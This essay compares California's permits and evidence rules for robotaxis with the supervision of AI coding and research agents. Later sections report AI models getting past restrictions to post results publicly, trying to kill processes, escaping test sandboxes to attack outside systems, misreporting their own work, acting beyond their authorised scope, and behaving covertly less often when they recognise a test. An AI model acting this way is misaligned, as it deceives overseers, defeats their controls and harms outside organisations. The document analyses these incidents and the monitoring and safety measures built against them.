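California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It published new draft rules in April 2025 and adopted the final version a year later. A company must get the permits in that order and, for ordinary cars, complete at least 50,000 miles of driving in each of the two testing phases (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

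| Step | Driver's seat | Main evidence required beforehand | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained test driver | Tests under controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads, and a safety case | No |
| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, a year's record of system failures, crashes and hard braking, and a safety case | No |
| Commercial deployment | Empty | 50,000 miles of driverless testing and a safety case | Yes, with a second agency's permit |

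A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules, lists what a safety case must cover, including how the company tests for dangers it has not foreseen, how it investigates crashes and how it trains remote staff. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. But before the first public test, the company decides whether the controlled tests went well enough.

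The permits also limit scope, which in driving is called the "operational design domain". This means the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the company designed the system. The 50,000 supervised miles must cover the whole domain. If a company later wants to change certain operating limits, it has to apply again and report its supervised testing in the new conditions. A company that has tested its cars only in a quiet suburb in fair weather should therefore not get permission to run them downtown in fog.

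To run a taxi service, a company with a DMV permit also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, applicants for driverless service must submit a plan for protecting passengers. The commissioners vote on each driverless deployment. Most changes the CPUC has considered since then are administrative. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, would let staff approve routine exemptions and would not require companies to request one for a car that lacks a rear-view mirror because it has no driver.

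### Why California stopped counting takeovers

For years, companies testing in California had to report every disengagement, meaning every switch out of autonomous mode. The 2026 rules dropped this requirement, even though a car that rarely needs its safety driver might seem nearly ready to drive without one. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

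Suppose company A tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. In 50,000 miles they take over 50 times, and 2 of those takeovers prevent a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait as long as they dare. Over the same distance, they take over 5 times, and 4 of those takeovers prevent a crash. Company B has a tenth as many takeovers, but its car would have crashed twice as often without a safety driver. A company can also lower its takeover count by testing on easy roads.

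Worse, a rule that rewards few takeovers gives companies a reason to discourage safety drivers from taking over. A driver who hesitates may hit someone, while the same hesitation by a physician rejecting a prescription takes a few minutes. Like an agreement rate, the takeover count partly measures the reviewer, but rewarding a low count can also make the supervised stage more dangerous.

The new rules require a report only when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies had asked for this change, which removes much of the noise from the reports. But a car may drive badly while everything in it works as designed, for example by misjudging a gap in traffic. If a company doesn't classify that as a system failure, the takeover could go unreported. The DMV will still receive data on crashes, hard braking and miles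 driven, which depend less on a company's own judgement.

Developers can learn more from a takeover by replaying it in simulation without the safety driver's intervention to see whether the car would have crashed. This is similar to keeping an AI's notes from before a physician edited them, except that the result also depends on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers react.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

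In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, US drivers killed 32,719 people in nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Even a fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

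That result would only show that the cars were no worse than people. Suppose they are really 20% safer, with a death rate of 0.872 per 100 million miles, and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' rate. The value 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference between the two rates is only 0.218 deaths per 100 million miles, and the formula squares it in the denominator, so n comes to about 11 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need more than 500 years.

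| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

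A safer car is in one respect harder to test, because it produces fewer events to count. The human benchmark also changes over time. US drivers killed 1.73 people per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that matched that rate would have been much less safe than human drivers in 2013. The developer is also unlikely to leave the software unchanged for the 12 years the test fleet needs to complete its miles.

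Insisting on proof of this kind would also do harm if the cars really are safer, because during each year of waiting people would die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Kalra and Paddock suggest that society might accept a weaker test, showing only that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. This could need fewer miles, but somebody would have to choose the margin.

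California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is far too low to prove that a car is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles, so an average driver would have about a 91% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance. The test car also has a safety driver to prevent crashes during those miles. The requirement is more useful for making companies encounter ordinary traffic and report what happened.

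### What companies use instead

Developers supplement test miles with simulation, staged scenarios on closed courses, mathematical analysis and separate tests of hardware and software. On a closed course, staff can safely repeat a situation that a car might meet once in a million miles, such as a child running out from behind a van. They can repeat it thousands of times in simulation, varying the speed or angle.

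A simulator can also estimate how often a car would crash. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 tests of Autoware Universe, a driving system, in simulated traffic that behaved more like real traffic than a fixed list of scenarios would. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. It was given the correct position of every nearby object, so the tests covered its decisions but not its ability to detect objects. A crash rate this high is also easy to measure. A car as safe as a human driver would have to drive hundreds of thousands of simulated miles for each crash, in traffic realistic enough for the crashes to indicate how the car would do on real roads.

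Another substitute is to measure a more common kind of harm. The table above shows that a few million miles can provide some evidence about injuries but none about deaths. This method therefore assumes that a car with fewer injuries will also have fewer deaths. That is plausible if the car avoids all kinds of crashes about equally well. It would be wrong if the software prevented many minor collisions but had a rare fault that made it fail to brake at high speed.

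Kalra and Paddock conclude that even all these methods together may not establish whether the cars are safe before the public starts using them. They recommend pilot services and rules that change as the evidence comes in. California's permits take a similar approach, letting a company start before anyone can know its fatality rate. The DMV then uses later data to decide whether to restrict or stop it.

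### Waymo's miles

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of 2015, its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly always with a trained operator ready to take control, and had been in 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury. A study at the time found that the cars had not driven far enough to show whether they injured people less often than human drivers did.

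The company combined this road testing with simulation and closed courses. It first removed the safety driver in the suburbs of Phoenix, and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It doesn't treat success in one city as enough for the next. According to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), Waymo planned to begin in Tokyo in 2025 by having people drive the cars to collect data.

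Waymo's main safety evidence comes from after it removed the safety driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crashes over 7.1 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat with those of human drivers. They took the human figures from police crash databases and adjusted for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes recorded by police.

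In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the same group extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes also fell by more than chance would explain. The breakdown matters because an overall average could hide a type of crash that the cars have more often than human drivers do.

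*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage, and covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government. Intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, as one would expect if Waymo's figures are right. But the mix would stay the same if a company's cars crashed twice as often in every category, so the comparison can't confirm that driverless cars crash less.

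Insurance claims provide another check, because they generally come from people seeking compensation rather than from Waymo's own crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Compared only with drivers of recent cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This comparison is fairer because Waymo's cars are also new. The insurance study and the crash comparison share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

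Death rates remain harder to judge. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the 95% upper confidence bound on their death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate.

However, Waymo is now accumulating miles far faster than a test fleet could. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025 and then added more than 29 million in under two months. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would have needed 16 months to drive that far. Within several years, the service may drive enough miles to detect a large reduction in deaths, which no company could have demonstrated before starting service.

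A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a fault that many of its cars share. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software made them drive into chains, gates and other barriers.

The same report describes a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 after the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. This counts as a failure in crash statistics, although many human drivers might have hit the child harder.

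### Tesla's path

Tesla's first safety drivers were its customers, who have to supervise the Full Self-Driving software in their own cars. When the company opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put employees in the cars as safety monitors, usually in the front passenger seat. On 3 September 2026 it started a commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can drive it if the software fails.

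Customers have driven many miles with Tesla's software, but those miles are weak evidence for removing the driver, because the drivers prevented some of the crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, reports that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in the company's safety reports within a year. City streets are harder to drive than motorways, so crashes per mile could rise even if the software stayed the same. Tesla says its software has one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Motorhead disputes Tesla's methods and argues that recent crashes have grown faster than miles.

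Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine robotaxi crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. With only nine crashes, the 95% interval runs from about one every 29,000 miles to one every 121,000. Jacobs puts the human rate at one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or about one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes.

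Even the favourable end of that interval is worse than the human figure. But the comparison is rough, because federal crash reports also include minor contacts that a human driver might never report. One of the nine crashes was a collision with an animal. Waymo's researchers spent much of their effort matching the definitions, and nobody has published an equally careful comparison for Tesla. The result is more worrying because the cars crashed this often with a monitor on board to intervene.

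By January 2026, the Austin total had reached 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries. For most of this period, Tesla asked the government to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but not judge who was at fault.

There is even less evidence about the Cybercab. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in roughly its first two months. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from this without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

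On the day the service began, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that a car without manual controls meets federal vehicle safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well software drives, so a favourable outcome would not show that Tesla was right to remove the monitors.

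Tesla's ride service in California still uses human drivers, and the CPUC doesn't classify it as an autonomous vehicle service, as a CPUC official explained on The Rideshare Guy's *The Driverless Digest*. Tesla therefore operates with more supervision in California than in another state. ExxonMobil's distinction between capability and permission applies here too, except that the government decides what is permitted in California and Tesla decides in the other state.

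### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. The CPUC approved expanded services for both companies on 10 August 2023. Cruise lost its permission to operate cars without a safety driver 75 days later.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then began to pull the car over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

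Pulling over is normally the cautious choice after a collision. California's rules call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. In this case, pulling over caused further harm because the software had not recognised where the woman was. Anyone relying on a safe default therefore has to validate it too, including in situations where the system has already made a mistake.

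The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the agency considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the crash.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that Cruise had intended to show regulators the full video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Cruise's staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". They also gave journalists an incomplete video because the company was preoccupied with blaming the other driver. The lawyers concluded that Cruise misunderstood "what regulatory authorities need to know and when they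 need to know it".

The failure to disclose mattered as much as the crash. The DMV has no staff in the cars and depends heavily on what companies tell it. If it can't trust a company's account of one serious accident, it has reason to doubt the company's other reports, including those that supported the permit.

The suspension took the form of a demotion, because Cruise could no longer operate driverless cars but could still test with safety drivers. Waymo's permits were unaffected. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that a few days later Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere. Cruise also hired an engineering firm to find the technical cause of the crash.

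Cruise never recovered from its suspension. The DMV told The Robot Report that "there is no set time for a suspension", and GM had lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023. In 2024 GM abandoned Cruise's robotaxis for self-driving technology in personal cars, according to a TechCrunch headline cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). The case shows that a regulator can return an AI to supervised work within weeks. It also suggests that a business built on unsupervised work may not survive a long return to supervision, which gives a company a strong motive to play down an accident.

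The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or forbid driving in certain weather, without stopping the whole service. That should make the agency more willing to act early. It can still revoke a permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the grounds include an "unreasonable risk" of causing or worsening an injury, and that the rules don't define "unreasonable". The wording about worsening an injury would cover what happened to the woman in San Francisco.

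### The person at the other end

Robotaxi companies employ people in remote centres to support cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and California distinguishes two jobs. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't handle, such as telling it which lane is open around a building site, but the software still does the driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car from a distance. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a special permit, while assistants need only an ordinary driving licence. The first draft of the regulations would have required a permit for both.

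Remote assistance is usually a form of escalation, since the car drives unsupervised until it requests help. But a company could assign one person to watch each car continuously on a screen, ready to stop it. The car would then still be supervised, so its "driverless" miles would be no better as evidence than miles with a safety driver. To tell the two arrangements apart, outsiders would need to know how many cars each person handles, how often the cars request help, and whether staff can intervene without a request.

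California's new data will only partly resolve this. Companies must describe in their safety cases what triggers a request for help and how quickly staff respond. They must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. But an incident doesn't count as an immobilisation if a remote assistant gets the car moving again with advice alone, so a company could report none for a car that needed such advice every mile.

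Remote staff can also cause accidents. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator hit a barricade at about 9 miles per hour. At other companies, remote workers mostly advise the software instead of driving. An assessment of Tesla's software might exclude these crashes, but they are relevant to a passenger choosing a taxi because the remote operator is part of the service.

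Even good remote staff may be unavailable when many cars need them at once. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each need half a minute of help every hour. On average, about eight assistants would be busy, so twenty should cope easily. But if a power cut disabled the city's traffic lights and every car asked for help at once, the last one would wait about 25 minutes, perhaps in the path of a fire engine. California requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and to order their cars out of a closed area within two minutes. Meeting both deadlines on an ordinary day may not show how much a company's unsupervised cars would depend on people during a blackout.

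## Software agents at AI companies

A robotaxi company removes the safety driver after months of testing and, in California, only with a regulator's permission. A programmer can give a software agent similar independence by changing a setting. The agent can write code, run commands, search the internet and send messages, and the programmer decides how much of this it may do without asking. The companies that build these agents use new models internally before releasing them, so their own staff are often the first to see how a model behaves with less supervision.

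### From single approvals to unattended runs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. This is prior review of one action at a time. If a programmer asks the agent to fix a fault in a shop's invoicing program, the programmer may have to approve edits to two files, the installation of a missing component, several tests and the upload of the new version. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", a form of automation bias in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

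A user can avoid clicking through prompts by letting the agent work in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. There the agent could edit and test the invoicing program freely but couldn't touch the shop's customer records. Somebody has to set up the sandbox and adjust it whenever the agent needs to do something new. Users can also switch off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The company presents its newer auto mode as a safer way to skip prompts.

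Some agents now work for hours or days towards a goal, and nobody could sensibly approve each of their actions.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What could stop a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or rejects every command and edit | The person, if still paying attention |
| Automatic approval within limits | Sets the limits beforehand | The limits, if they have no gaps |
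| Long unattended run | Sets a goal and comes back later | Monitoring software, or a person it alerts |

These settings change the agent's permission, not its capability.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It compared new and experienced Claude Code users, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

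| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

According to Anthropic, people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, as a safety driver does.

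That may be true of many users, but the figures don't measure how many, because they count users who watch closely without interrupting the same as users who aren't watching at all. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that they don't intervene much more often than beginners. The reasons for interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

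Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew steadily from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. Their length did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to the growth, along with the models' abilities.

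Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual tool uses by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of these actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of supervision is probably lower than these figures.

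### Whether habit amounts to validation

The best argument for trusting users' judgement is that they see the results. A programmer can run the agent's code to see whether it works, which a patient can't do with a prescription. After hundreds of sessions, she probably knows better than any regulator how the agent handles her code. Anthropic's staff also seem to have gained from giving the agent more freedom. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

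A user may turn off approval prompts because they annoy her, not because the agent has proved reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that its default settings push beginners towards approving each action, so part of the later move away from doing so may be users choosing the setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The experienced group is unusual too. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. People whose agent had ruined a week's work may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so the group would not include them.

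Even a perfect record would leave considerable uncertainty. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above 0.4% per session. At five sessions a day, a 0.4% rate would mean a serious failure about every seven weeks. The record also combines very different actions. Hundreds of good edits are little evidence about whether the agent should delete a whole code repository, yet full automatic approval covers both.

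A person's habit of running the agent without approval prompts is reasonable evidence that the agent is useful to that person, but it isn't validation, because nobody has stated the task, the acceptable failure rate or the conditions for restoring the prompts. A team could get closer to validation by writing these down, allowing one kind of unprompted action at a time and checking a random sample of what the agent did.

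Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic profits when its agents are convenient, but approval fatigue is a real problem and the proposed alternative is sensible. Someone would still have to check that the people who can intervene are watching.

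The agent can also limit its own freedom by asking for help, a form of escalation. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments. Failing to ask is much more dangerous once nobody approves the agent's actions.

### A model that kept trying

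Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened next.

Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way past it. In one evaluation, staff told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed those instead, getting around restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside systems and posting the result publicly.

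OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leaked information was a better way to train a small language model, and the damage was slight. If the post had contained customers' data, closing it would have been just as ineffective.

In another case, the model deliberately worked around a control that blocked it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A person reviewing the steps one by one might have approved them all.

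OpenAI then demoted the model by pausing internal access. It restored access in stages:

1. Staff turned the incidents into new tests.
2. They trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.
3. They added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.
4. They made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.
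5. They replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.
6. The company restored limited access, with monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is one of the most complete public accounts of a demotion and return. The replay is similar to rerunning a developer's recorded cases after an update, and it uses real work instead of invented tasks. But OpenAI built its safeguards from the same kinds of failure it replayed, so the replay is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The model also doesn't always repeat its behaviour when staff recreate a situation, so a replay without misbehaviour may be luck.

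The severity ratings are open to question too. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model tried to end every process on a machine that it had permission to end. The command did little harm because it timed out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it. This seems right for deciding how much freedom a model should have, since the next command might not time out.

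The monitor also leaves an important decision to the user, who wants the task finished. Many of the clinicians in Nairobi acknowledged red warnings and carried on. OpenAI has been tuning the monitor to interrupt people less, which may keep them from dismissing alerts out of habit, as long as the tuning doesn't also remove warnings they need.

Mowshowitz praised the pause in an earlier post, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, but doubted that monitoring would work for long. He argues that if a model tends to get around restrictions to finish its task, fixing individual incidents leaves that tendency in place while the model gets better at evading them. Training the model to remember instructions, as OpenAI did, addresses one possible cause, but it can't be a complete fix, because the model's comments showed that it knew it was getting around the control.

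### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the new model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem one of "scope authorization".

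These faults are especially serious in an agent that works alone. Escalation fails if the agent doesn't ask when it reaches the limit of its scope. If it then misreports its work, retrospective review may also fail, unless the reviewer has an independent record.

Releasing a model isn't quite the same as letting it work unsupervised, since customers can still choose to approve each action. But if OpenAI's customers behave like Anthropic's, many will soon stop doing so. By withholding the model, OpenAI refused to let it work unsupervised anywhere, including for customers who would have supervised it badly.

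The case also shows the danger of relying on an earlier version's record when judging a new one, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of how well a model keeps to what people want.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. The company has rejected this version but hopes to train further models from the same base. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

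### When a model recognises a test

A good record is most useful if the agent behaves the same way after people stop checking. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined whether this holds by looking for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Their 26 evaluations contained more than 180 simulated environments, chosen to be unlike the model's training.

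Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but its written reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer and unawareness made them more common. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

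The experiment shows that a test score may depend on whether the model classifies the situation as a test. It took place entirely in simulations, with a model that is now old, so it doesn't show how often current agents misbehave in real work.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1%, while the rate in real work could be 5%. Running 10,000 tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the higher rate.

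The same problem could affect a supervised period, since a request for approval signals that somebody is watching. Tests built from real work, like OpenAI's replays, might help, and so might reviewing a random sample of finished runs without announcing which ones. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now proposes that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress.

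### Longer tasks and wider access

An agent that behaves identically in tests and in practice may still meet situations that its record doesn't cover, such as longer tasks. If one action in 10,000 does harm and the actions are independent, the chance that a task includes a harmful action is 0.2% for 20 actions and 18% for 2,000. A company with an excellent record on short tasks could see serious failures every week after moving to long ones, even if the agent's rate of harmful actions stayed the same.

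Long tasks also give an agent more chances to forget an instruction or try again after a refusal. OpenAI's older models, for instance, had given up on posting the benchmark result because they never found a way to do it, so their clean record was partly due to their limited ability. Once a more persistent model arrived, the restrictions themselves had to be strong enough to stop it, and some were too weak.

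An agent's mistakes can do more harm when it has wider access. An agent that can only read an invoicing program can at worst misunderstand it, but one with access to email and payments could send the wrong invoice to every customer. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese account of the November post, reports that OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, the messaging system Slack, code and company infrastructure. The record from a sandbox contains no mistakes involving these systems because the agent couldn't reach them.

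A company should probably change only one condition of an agent's work at a time. An agent with a good record on short tasks could try longer ones with the same access, and receive more access only after reviewers have seen how it handles them.

### Tests that reached other organisations

In 2026, test environments at several companies failed to keep AI from affecting outside systems, though people tend to assume that an AI in a test environment, like one in shadow mode, can't do so. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their AI had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. It reports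 about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, some involving US government agencies' websites.

These evaluations became unsupervised operation as soon as they affected other organisations' computers. Nobody had approved the actions, and those organisations had not agreed to take part. Patients who use Utah's renewal service at least receive a notice that they are dealing with an AI.

OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use and large training runs because it considered these the riskiest. According to the New York Times report, two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring models properly during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had slowed some development.

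After the attack, OpenAI stopped many research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. This pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour.

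OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but up to an hour may pass before anyone acts, which is about as long as the long-horizon model needed to find a weakness in its sandbox.

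On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a fault in its isolation. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The company has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the delay in stopping a model now comes from noticing a problem and deciding what it means, so a faster control won't shorten it much.

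OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment so that staff can find weaknesses first. Better isolation protects other people, but it may make a test less like ordinary work. A model tested without access to real websites will first use one later, when it works with staff or customers. The more artificial environment could also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

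### Making a case before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally become a safety case, like the one California requires from robotaxi companies. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

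During reinforcement learning, a model may carry out huge numbers of tasks with real tools, and nobody approves each action. This is a reason to demand such an argument before training, even though nobody is using the model yet. The September incident happened during reinforcement learning.

The documentation would explain how developers had trained the model to behave, how they would contain it and how they would monitor it. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes who would judge it:

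1. Someone other than the authors writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
3. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
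4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, staff put into effect a plan to pause all the affected runs.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

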